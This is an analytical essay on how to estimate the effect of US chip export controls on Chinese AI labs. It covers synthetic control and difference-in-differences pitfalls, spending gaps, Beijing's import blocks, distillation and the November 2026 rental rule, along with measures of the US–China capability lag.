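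In the same data, China's share of world AI supercomputer performance rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15 percent by March 2025. Not all of that fall can be attributed to the controls, because rapid American growth would have reduced everyone else's share anyway. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the researchers are unsure whether the 40 percent peak was real.

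Europe, though, is too small to serve as a counterfactual. Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. A European trend would depend on a few models, and one well-funded lab could change it. Some countries outside Europe are unsuitable because the October 2023 rule required licenses for chip exports to them too.

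### A weighted blend of countries

When no single country is a good match, economists often use the synthetic control method. They take a weighted average of untreated countries that resembles the treated country before the policy, and use that average as the counterfactual afterwards. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification on West German income per person. The stand-in for West Germany is 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands, and its income per person closely follows West Germany's from 1960 to 1990.

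A blend of countries that matches China has to combine one country with far more compute and others with far less. Suppose that before the controls the United States has 100 units of compute, China 25 and a third country 5. A blend of 21 percent United States and 79 percent third country matches China. If the United States then grows to 1,000 units and the third country to 20, the blend rises to about 226 units. The United States contributes about 210 of them, so the method is mostly comparing China with the United States.

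The result also depends on the scale. If the researcher matches logarithms, the weights become 54 and 46 percent and the blend comes to only 164. Abadie warns against averaging countries that differ greatly from the treated one, even if their average matches it, and advises against using the method if no combination is credible.

Deciding whether to include the United States in the blend is also a problem. Abadie recommends leaving out any country that had a large shock of its own if the treated country would not have shared it. American investment in AI surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the United States belongs in the blend only if Chinese companies would have had a similar surge without the controls. But the researcher would need to know how fast Chinese labs would have grown, which is what the method is meant to estimate.

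There is also too little data from before the policy. The longer a blend tracks the treated country before the policy, the less likely the match is luck. There are 30 years of such data for West Germany, but only about four for large language models before the first chip rule. Abadie notes that small effects are hard to distinguish from a country's ordinary fluctuations. Those fluctuations can be large here, because one large training run can multiply a small country's total.

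There are also too few countries for a convincing significance test. The usual test treats each comparison country in turn as if it had received the policy, and counts how often the resulting false effect is at least as large as the effect estimated for China. With J comparison countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (J + 1), which is about 17 percent for five countries. Reaching the customary 5 percent would take at least 19 comparison countries, many more than have labs near the frontier.

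### Chinese firms less dependent on Nvidia

Comparing Chinese labs that relied on Nvidia with Chinese labs that used domestic chips would hold government, market and language constant. It would require assuming that the controls barely affected the second group.

Before the controls, hardly any Chinese labs trained their models on Chinese chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Blablová and Rahman. The first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024, 15 months after the first export rule.

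The controls affected which chips labs use, so sorting labs by their current chips would partly sort them by how they responded to the controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, because official H20 exports paused after the April 2025 restriction. Many labs use both companies' chips. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, planned to serve users with Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

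The controls also affect labs that use Huawei chips. Limits on chipmaking tools restrict how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei, and labs that lose access to Nvidia compete for those same chips. Suppose the controls lower Nvidia-dependent labs' scores on some test by 8 points and Huawei-dependent labs' scores by 3. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 5 points, which understates the loss for the first group and doesn't measure the loss for the second. The comparison could still help show whether labs that depended more on Nvidia lost more, if the researcher sorted labs by the chips they used before August 2022.

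### When the controls affect the comparison group

All these comparisons assume no interference, meaning that restricting Chinese labs does not change the results of the labs they are compared with. CSIS gives a strong reason to doubt this. Nvidia has had more buyers than chips since 2022, so any chip it did not sell to China could go to another buyer, usually an American company. In September 2024, Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive for more chips.

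Suppose Nvidia makes 100 chips. Without the controls, 20 would go to China and 80 to the United States. The controls cut China's share to 5, and the other 95 go to the United States. China has lost 15 chips, but the difference between the countries has grown by 30, from 60 to 90. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore be twice China's true loss.

The error is much smaller when the gap is measured as a ratio. The ratio of American to Chinese chips rises from 4 to 19. China's loss multiplies it by 4, and the American gain multiplies it by only 1.19, because 15 extra chips add little to the 80 the United States would have had anyway. Epoch AI's study compares growth rates, so diverted chips probably distort it only slightly.

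The trade-off may also be less than one for one. Nvidia kept making the H800 and H20 for China, and those chips used some of the same scarce production capacity. Larger Chinese orders might also have persuaded Nvidia's suppliers to expand sooner.

Chipmaking tools raise the same problem. Allen argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the advanced tools China could not buy went to the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe instead. A study that used factories there as a benchmark for Chinese ones would be comparing China with places that had benefited from the restrictions on it.

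American and Chinese labs also learn from each other. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and American labs have adopted some of them. Chinese labs learn from American papers and models, and from conversations. For example, CSIS cites a report that DeepSeek's founder met OpenAI employees in San Francisco in mid-2024. Such knowledge can save a lot of compute. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 to find out what works, and a lab that already knows can skip many of those experiments.

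Learning changes what the comparison measures. Suppose the loss of chips costs Chinese labs 6 points, the diverted chips gain American labs 4, and Chinese labs recover 3 points by copying American discoveries. Chinese labs end up 3 points lower than they would have without the controls, and American labs end up 4 points higher. Difference-in-differences gives −3 − 4 = −7, which overstates both the policy's effect on Chinese labs (−3) and the direct effect of their lost compute (−6).

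Abadie suggests leaving out the countries that a policy affects indirectly, or at least working out which way they bias the estimate. If reunification hurt Austria's economy, for example, the estimated damage to West Germany is too small. Diverted chips instead helped the comparison group, which makes China's loss look too large. Leaving out every affected country is impossible here, because labs everywhere can read the same papers and download the same open models.

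### Allen: China might already be ahead

Gregory Allen argues in his CSIS paper on DeepSeek that without the controls China might already lead the United States in AI. In Senate testimony in December 2025, he said it was possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. His argument rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

Before the controls, China was already close to the United States in AI research. Chinese organizations produced more AI patents than American ones and nearly as many highly cited papers. But patents and citations are weak evidence of the ability to build a frontier model. The CSIS paper calls DeepSeek the first Chinese lab to demonstrate breakthroughs at or near the frontier of basic AI research, and DeepSeek's main papers date from 2024 and 2025. If that is right, China's position in 2022 was weaker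 than the counts suggest.

Allen also argues that leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centers as American ones before the controls. But without the controls, China would have the lead only if its companies had also matched the surge in American spending after 2022.

The premise that chips are China's main constraint has better support. Besides DeepSeek's founder, Allen quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Both have an interest in getting more chips, but they had little reason to invent a shortage. Their remarks show that the constraint was real, but they don't show how far ahead Chinese labs would be without it.

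The last premise, which Allen leaves mostly unstated, is that Nvidia would have supplied enough chips to one place. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s, split equally among four Chinese companies, would give each 750,000 in the first year. A data center with that many chips would be nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, which McGuire describes as the largest operating at the time. A Chinese cluster of a million chips would therefore have been plausible if Nvidia had sold freely. The chips alone would have cost $25 billion to $60 billion, at Allen's price of $25,000 to $60,000 each.

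It is harder to believe that China would have led in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models at the start of 2025 were about two years of growth behind the rest of the world, which is a gap of roughly 8 times at a growth rate of 2.9 times a year. If Chinese compute had grown as fast as everyone else's from October 2022, it would have been about 3 times larger by the start of 2025, but still well behind. China could perhaps have led in capability with less compute, since its models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

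In his testimony, Allen warns against drawing conclusions about export controls from "cursory anecdotal evidence". His examples are solar cells and electric cars, two industries China came to lead without American export controls to provoke it. The warning also applies to Allen's own counterfactual, in which China leads in AI. That outcome is possible, but the evidence doesn't make it the most likely one.

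### Miller: SMIC with ASML's best machines

The historian Chris Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, considers how the Chinese chip industry would have developed if ASML had been free to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. SMIC would have received its first one in 2019. Miller expects that the company would then have bought many more, that Beijing would have increased its investment, and that Western chipmakers would have cut theirs because Chinese competition made investing less profitable. SMIC would have ended up a close second to TSMC in advanced chips, ahead of Samsung and Intel.

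The evidence for the first step is unusually strong for a counterfactual. Allen cites a report that SMIC ordered a machine in April 2018, and CSIS's sources said SMIC planned to develop its production process with European research labs such as Imec.

The later steps are weaker because good machines are not enough to keep up with TSMC. Samsung and Intel could buy the same ones and still fell behind, so Miller's ranking holds only if SMIC would have learned faster than two more experienced companies. Toolmakers might have helped it do so. According to Allen, before October 2022 they trained Chinese customers, solved production problems for them, and sometimes did research on advanced processes under contract. SMIC's current results don't show how well it would have done with better tools. Blablová and Rahman put the share of its 7-nanometer chips that work at below 50 percent, compared with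 90 percent at TSMC, but that is partly because SMIC lacks those tools.

Miller's evidence that Western companies would have retreated comes from older chips. China could freely buy the tools to make these, and its expansion discouraged investment elsewhere. But older chips are easier to make. An analysis by Bernstein Research, which Allen cites, found that the complexity of each market segment and its technology predicted China's progress toward self-sufficiency better than export controls did. China's success in older chips therefore probably overstates what SMIC would have achieved in advanced ones.

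Allen's and Miller's counterfactuals remove different policies, so their effects can't simply be added together. Allen's million-chip cluster requires only that Washington had not limited chip sales from 2022, while Miller's scenario removes the US pressure on the Netherlands that began in 2018. If SMIC had become a large producer of AI chips, Chinese labs would have needed fewer from Nvidia, and losing access to Nvidia's chips would have hurt them less.

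The effects of the two policies are also hard to separate because they overlap in time. Tool limits take years to affect models, and the machine SMIC did not get in 2019 would have begun to matter only between 2023 and 2025. The chip limits of 2022 and 2023 should have started to affect models in about the same years, so a slowdown then could be due to either policy.

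## Other causes that moved at the same time: money, Beijing's policy and distillation

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, and American companies then began spending on AI at a rate Chinese companies did not match. Comparing the two countries' labs before and after October 2022 therefore mixes the effects of the controls and the spending boom. Since then, Beijing has kept out American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell, and American labs have accused Chinese labs of distilling American models.

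### The spending gap

The best data on Chinese labs' budgets come from MiniMax and Z.AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic. Both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and in the process they disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set those figures beside an estimate for OpenAI:

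| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent 14 times as much as the other two combined, and did so in an earlier period, so the gap in any single period was probably wider. Z.AI's figure is somewhat low because it covers only fees to outside providers, not the hardware the company owns.

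It is easy to mistake a gap in budgets for an effect of export controls. Suppose an American lab's compute grows tenfold after 2022. A Chinese lab has enough money to triple its compute, but under the controls it only doubles it. The American lab's growth factor is then five times the Chinese lab's. Money accounts for a factor of 3.3 (10 / 3) and the controls for 1.5 (3 / 2), but difference-in-differences would attribute the whole factor of 5 to the controls.

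### Could the labs not buy chips, or not afford them?

Liang Wenfeng was answering a question about raising funds when he said DeepSeek's problem was chip bans and never money. In the same interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people, but "definitely not capital." DeepSeek was unusual in 2024 because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything.

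Two years later, in June 2026, DeepSeek did raise outside money for the first time. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported that the round brought in more than 50 billion yuan. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026) gave a lower figure, over $6.7 billion, and said the money was for the company's costly AI development. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in another round that included state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Liang may still have been right in 2024, since frontier models have become much more expensive. But his remark is poor evidence about DeepSeek in 2026, and it was never evidence about labs without a hedge fund behind them.

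Lack of money probably limited how much compute MiniMax and Z.AI could use. Denain and Wu assume that renting an H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, the two labs' combined $357 million would pay for 14,000 to 27,000 chips running all year. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies bought 790,000 A800s and H800s before the October 2023 ban, so the two labs were paying for the equivalent of 2 to 3 percent of them. With more money, they could have outbid some of the companies using the rest.

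A single Chinese lab with twice the budget could buy more compute, but if every lab's budget doubled, they would mostly bid up the price of the same chips, apart from whatever extra they could rent abroad or smuggle in. The controls can also make a shortage look like a lack of money, because a shortage raises prices. A lab with $200 million can rent 100 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, but only about 67 million if the controls push the price to $3. Its managers would correctly say that they couldn't afford more compute, even though the controls had caused the loss.

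Tencent is the clearest case of a company with money it could not spend on chips. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reported that the company's capital spending fell 24 percent from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan, in the third quarter of 2025, and that it would miss its target for the year. Yet at the end of March 2026 Tencent still had 147 billion yuan more cash than debt, according to *小微日活3000万* (2026), by the Chinese commentator 卫夕指北. By the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending had risen more than sixfold, to 81.4 billion yuan, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). Tencent also prepaid so much for compute that it ended that quarter with net debt of 13.7 billion yuan.

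Even so, the 2025 chip shortage may not have affected Tencent's models. *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model* (Sun) reports that Martin Lau, the company's president, said Tencent put its own needs first when chips were scarce and rented out fewer to customers. Lau had an interest in reassuring investors about Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, but his account is plausible because a company short of chips would sensibly cut rentals first.

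### Confounders and consequences

A researcher who wants to remove the effect of the boom might compare only labs that spend similar amounts. Tencent shows the danger in this, because the controls themselves seem to have reduced its spending in 2025. Whether to adjust for a change depends on whether the controls caused it. A small causal diagram makes the difference visible:

- investment boom → American labs' budgets → American models
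- chip controls → chips that Chinese labs can get → Chinese models
- chip controls → Beijing's import policy → chips that Chinese labs can get → Chinese models

The investment boom is a confounder that the controls did not cause, so adjusting for it improves the estimate of their effect. Beijing's import policy is a mediator, meaning that the controls affect Chinese models partly through it. Adjusting for the policy would remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

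Spending can be both a separate cause of a lab's results and an effect of the controls. Suppose that without the controls, a Chinese lab would have spent $100 million on compute and scored 66 on a test. With them, it cannot get enough chips, so it spends $70 million and scores 60. An American lab that spends $70 million also scores 60. A researcher comparing labs with equal budgets would find no effect, although the controls lowered the Chinese lab's score by 6 points. The researcher could avoid this by matching labs on what they spent before August 2022, but the spending boom came later, so most of its effect would remain.

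### Beijing's choices

In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Washington would allow H20 sales again. Beijing's response was low-key, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, and in the following weeks Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. They went further with the H200. *Where Are They Now* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) describes a January 2026 directive to block its import and official advice to companies not to buy it unless necessary.

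In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them. Lutnick had a motive for saying so, since it made the decision to allow the sales look harmless. But Kok and colleagues cite a report from November that supports his claim. It said Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

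The share of this lost compute attributable to US controls depends on what Beijing would have done without them. Suppose a lab would have 100 units of compute if neither government interfered. The US rules remove 20 units and Beijing's import block removes another 20, leaving 60.

| What Beijing would have blocked without US controls | Compute without US controls | Actual compute | Effect of US controls |
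|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 10 units | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| The same 20 units | 80 | 60 | −20 |

A researcher who adjusts for the import block gets −20 in every row, which understates the effect of the US controls unless Beijing would have blocked imports anyway. Ignoring the block and comparing 60 with 100 gives −40 in every row, which attributes all of Beijing's choices to Washington, including any that Beijing would have made without the controls.

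Beijing's record before the controls suggests that the truth is nearer the top of the table. China already wanted to make its own chips, but it let companies buy Nvidia's best ones. Kumar and Sahu put Nvidia's former share of the Chinese market at over 95 percent. American rules that changed every few months gave Beijing a much stronger reason to avoid depending on Nvidia. But Huawei's chips have improved since 2022, and Beijing might by now have protected them from competition even without a threat from Washington.

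Even if the whole block was a response to the controls, lifting them would not necessarily undo it. Washington loosened its limits in January 2026, but hardly any H200s arrived. So if the whole block was a response, the table's −40 would be a fair estimate of the controls' effect but a poor guide to what would happen if they were removed.

State support for Chinese chips works in the other direction, because it gives labs compute they would otherwise lack. Ganglani reports that Lau expects the controls to "speed up" the domestic chip industry. Kumar and Sahu report that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2020. This share is a weak measure of extra compute, since it would also rise if Chinese output stayed the same and Nvidia sold less.

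Not every purchase of Huawei chips reflects a shortage. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors. According to the minutes, Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and Liang said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. He also said that his larger competitors needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

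Adjusting for Beijing's policy can also introduce an error. Beijing is freer to block Nvidia's chips when Huawei's are good, and good Huawei chips help Chinese labs whether or not there is a block. Comparing years with and without a block would then make the block look harmless, or even helpful, to the labs.

### What distillation saves

A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from experiments and training runs that another company paid for. It still has to train its own model, but it can reach a given level of performance with less compute.

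Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. One experiment used DeepSeek's R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to do equally well on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. This large difference suggests that results on any single benchmark are a bad guide to the saving.

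Broader comparisons give smaller estimates of distillation's effect. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. These reductions in data and parameters don't translate directly into reductions in compute.

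Epoch AI adds four caveats:

1. Small models absorb less. On the AIME mathematics contest R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion only 28.9 percent.
2. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, particularly when they have to recall facts.
3. American labs can keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers.
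4. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually also takes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the lab has to supply the compute for that itself.

Its overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several times but does not close it.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than to either of the others. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text this way, and about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. American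 labs have also accused Z.AI, but the public evidence is thin. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.AI's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but this could also happen because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

These accusations come from competitors, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the models improved. Denain and Wu looked for indirect evidence of copying in how the labs used their compute. A lab that copies should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this, but Z.AI's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, although that figure is somewhat too low because it still counts the experiments for Hailuo. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of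 error.

### American compute in Chinese results

Distillation makes compute look less important than it is. Suppose each halving of compute lowers a lab's score on some test by 6 points, and the controls cut the lab's compute to a quarter. Those two halvings alone would lower the score by 12 points. But distillation makes the remaining compute 2.8 times as effective, which offsets 1.5 halvings, or 9 points, so the score falls by only 3. A researcher who divides 3 points by two halvings concludes that each halving lowers the score by 1.5 points, a quarter of the true figure.

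The policy effect in this example depends on why the lab distills. If it does so only because it is short of chips, the controls caused the 9-point gain as well as the 12-point loss, and their net effect is a loss of 3 points. If it would have distilled just as much anyway, the effect of the controls is the full 12-point loss. A before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 3 points either way, because the models the lab learns from came out after the controls began. Both motives are plausible, since copying a stronger model takes little compute, which is useful to any lab that is behind and more so to one that is short of compute.

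Distillation also ties Chinese results to American spending. When an American lab doubles its compute and sells access to a better model, labs that distill it get better outputs to train on. The lag between Chinese and American models could then stay the same for some time even as the gap in compute grew. A steady lag is therefore weaker evidence of how many chips Chinese labs have than of how quickly they can learn from the newest American models.

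### November 2026: two restrictions in one month

The US rule on renting chips abroad came as OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distill. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and the American labs clamping down on Chinese developers at the same time.

This rule's timing made it look more like a natural experiment than earlier rules. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the administration issued it in the wake of Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. If the resignation helped to set the date, the timing depended less on how well Chinese labs were doing. But even a random date would not separate the rule's effect from that of the safeguards, since both began to affect the same labs at about the same time.

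One of The Business Times's sources said the safeguards were part of the reason Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, missed its November release. The rule can explain little of the delay, because it was only days old and existing rentals could continue until February, although Nvidia had begun restricting rentals earlier in the month. The same source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI may lose less than labs that rent all their computing power, because it has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips.

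On November 23, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. A researcher who only counted releases would see no gap in November and miss the delay to the planned flagship.

Moonshot is exposed to both restrictions. A person familiar with the company said that safeguards had slowed its work, and it has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. It also trains its models on rented chips abroad. Moonshot expects that losing access to those chips entirely would stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, which would delay its next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027. That is a worst case, because the rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in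 Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Tencent attributed its expected delay to the rule. Lau told analysts on November 18 that training the next Hunyuan model would take longer, but gave no date. Since April, Tencent had released a preview or full version about every two months, most recently on November 4, and 卫夕指北 writes that the market had expected the next around the turn of the year. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. He also said that Tencent was leaving some prepaid compute contracts.

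Alibaba was less definite. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the next year's products and services, and that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, from 53 percent for AI and cloud in the latest quarter. He said it was "too early" to judge the effect on the Qwen models, whose flagship, Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had launched earlier that week. Wu said the company's own chips could already train very large models, but he did not expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028.

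| Company | Already reported in November | Stated cause | Forecast | Stated cause of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned release | Safeguards, in part | Release in early 2027 or later | Compute rule |
| Moonshot | Slower work | Safeguards | A year or more between major releases | Losing all compute abroad |
| Tencent | No late model | | Next Hunyuan takes longer | Compute rule |
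| Alibaba | No late model | | Effects on products and services in 2027, unclear for Qwen | Compute rule |

Safeguards were the stated cause of the delays that had already happened, while the delays attributed to the compute rule were all still to come. Anyone who cites November 2026 as proof that losing compute slows Chinese labs is therefore citing predictions. They may well come true, and Benjamin Ho of Maybank also expects new models to arrive much more slowly. But the people making them are not neutral, since a lab that is late for ordinary technical reasons could blame either of these outside causes. Most of the details about Z.AI and Moonshot also come from unnamed sources.

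If the predicted delays occur, dividing them between the two causes will be hard, because losing access to distillation increases the compute a lab needs while the rule reduces the compute it can get. Suppose a model takes 40 units of compute to train with distillation and 100 without it. A lab with 20 units a month finishes in 2 months. Safeguards that block distillation would alone raise that to 5 months, and a rule that halved the lab's compute would alone raise it to 4. Both together would raise it to 10. The separate delays of 3 and 2 months add up to 5, but the joint delay is 8, so 3 months of it come from the combination.

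The two effects can be separated if they are measured as multiples, because the safeguards make training take 2.5 times as long, the rule makes it take twice as long, and both together make it take 5 times as long. To use this, a researcher would need to know how long training takes under one restriction without the other. Moonshot's training times can't show this, because the company faces both restrictions. Tencent's might come closer if it relies little on distillation, but Tencent also has far more money than Moonshot to spend on replacing the compute it loses.

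## Which outcome to measure

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how far it trailed the best American models depended on the test. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives most weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's broader Capabilities Index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. Someone could therefore pick a result to support either the view that the chip controls failed or the view that they worked.

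### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't cover the whole period since 2022, because once the best models get nearly everything right it stops telling them apart. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models have scores on several of them. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

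score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so Epoch AI expects a model at 140 to score 25 percent and a model at 150 to score 72 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no information about compute, country or release date. It assumes that one number can sum up a model, which works poorly for models like Kimi K3, which is strong at coding and weak at hacking.

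By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The gap for any one model is much less certain. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025, and scored 144.6, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. But the 90 percent interval for its score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the top of that range, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about five months behind, and at the bottom, at least ten. A two-month change in the gap from one Chinese release to the next could easily be noise.

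Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 percent in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Such percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI was 6 percent below that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model at the time. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score and difficulty, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would fall to less than 1 percent.

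Most of the newer figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that these had trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since.

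Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese models, because some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and some American models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are open-weight.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader is at 160 and the follower at 148, and both have been gaining 2 points a month. Both gaps are six months. If a chip shortage now halves the follower's pace to 1 point a month, the backward-looking gap is still six months, but the forward-looking gap doubles to 12. When the follower reaches 160 a year later, the leader is at 184 and the backward-looking gap is also 12 months.

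The forward-looking gap is therefore more useful for judging a recent policy, but measuring it requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an ECI of 161 and extended the trend in Chinese models, projecting that they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release in April 2026. Using the steeper trend in Moonshot's models alone, scaling01 projected a match in December 2026, a gap of 8.6 months.

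These forecasts may be too pessimistic about the Chinese labs. By November 4, less than five months after Claude Fable 5 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Progress Index. scaling01 put Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. But the Progress Index and the ECI differ, so the forecasts could still be right on the ECI.

### What a steady gap can hide

A constant gap in months is compatible with a growing gap in compute. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G a year. The leader then had the follower's level this long ago:

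lag in years = log R / log G

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. These figures are consistent if compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency improves threefold a year and both countries use the same methods. R is then 7 and G is 15, which gives a lag of 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If faster American progress raised G to 50, the lag in months would stay the same if R rose to about 17, more than double its original value.

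Distillation and copied methods can also keep the lag steady while the compute gap widens, though probably not forever. If training compute follows Epoch AI's preferred trends, Chinese labs would have to improve their compute efficiency relative to their rivals' by a factor of 1.7 every year to keep the lag constant.

The gap alone also doesn't show what the controls did, because nobody observes what it would have been without them. The controls could have worked even if the gap shrank from ten months to five, since it might otherwise have shrunk to one.

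A model can lag behind the best closed models for reasons other than export controls. No export rule keeps Amazon from buying Nvidia's best chips, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out on December 1. That was almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

### Measurement errors and their direction

**Unreleased American models** make Chinese labs look closer than they are. Tang Jie, Z.AI's chief scientist, said in January 2026 that the gap might even be widening because American companies had many models they had not released, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June, three and a half months later. Chinese labs also take some time to release a finished model, so comparing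 public models understates the gap only by the difference between the two delays. If the Chinese delay is half a month, that difference is three months.

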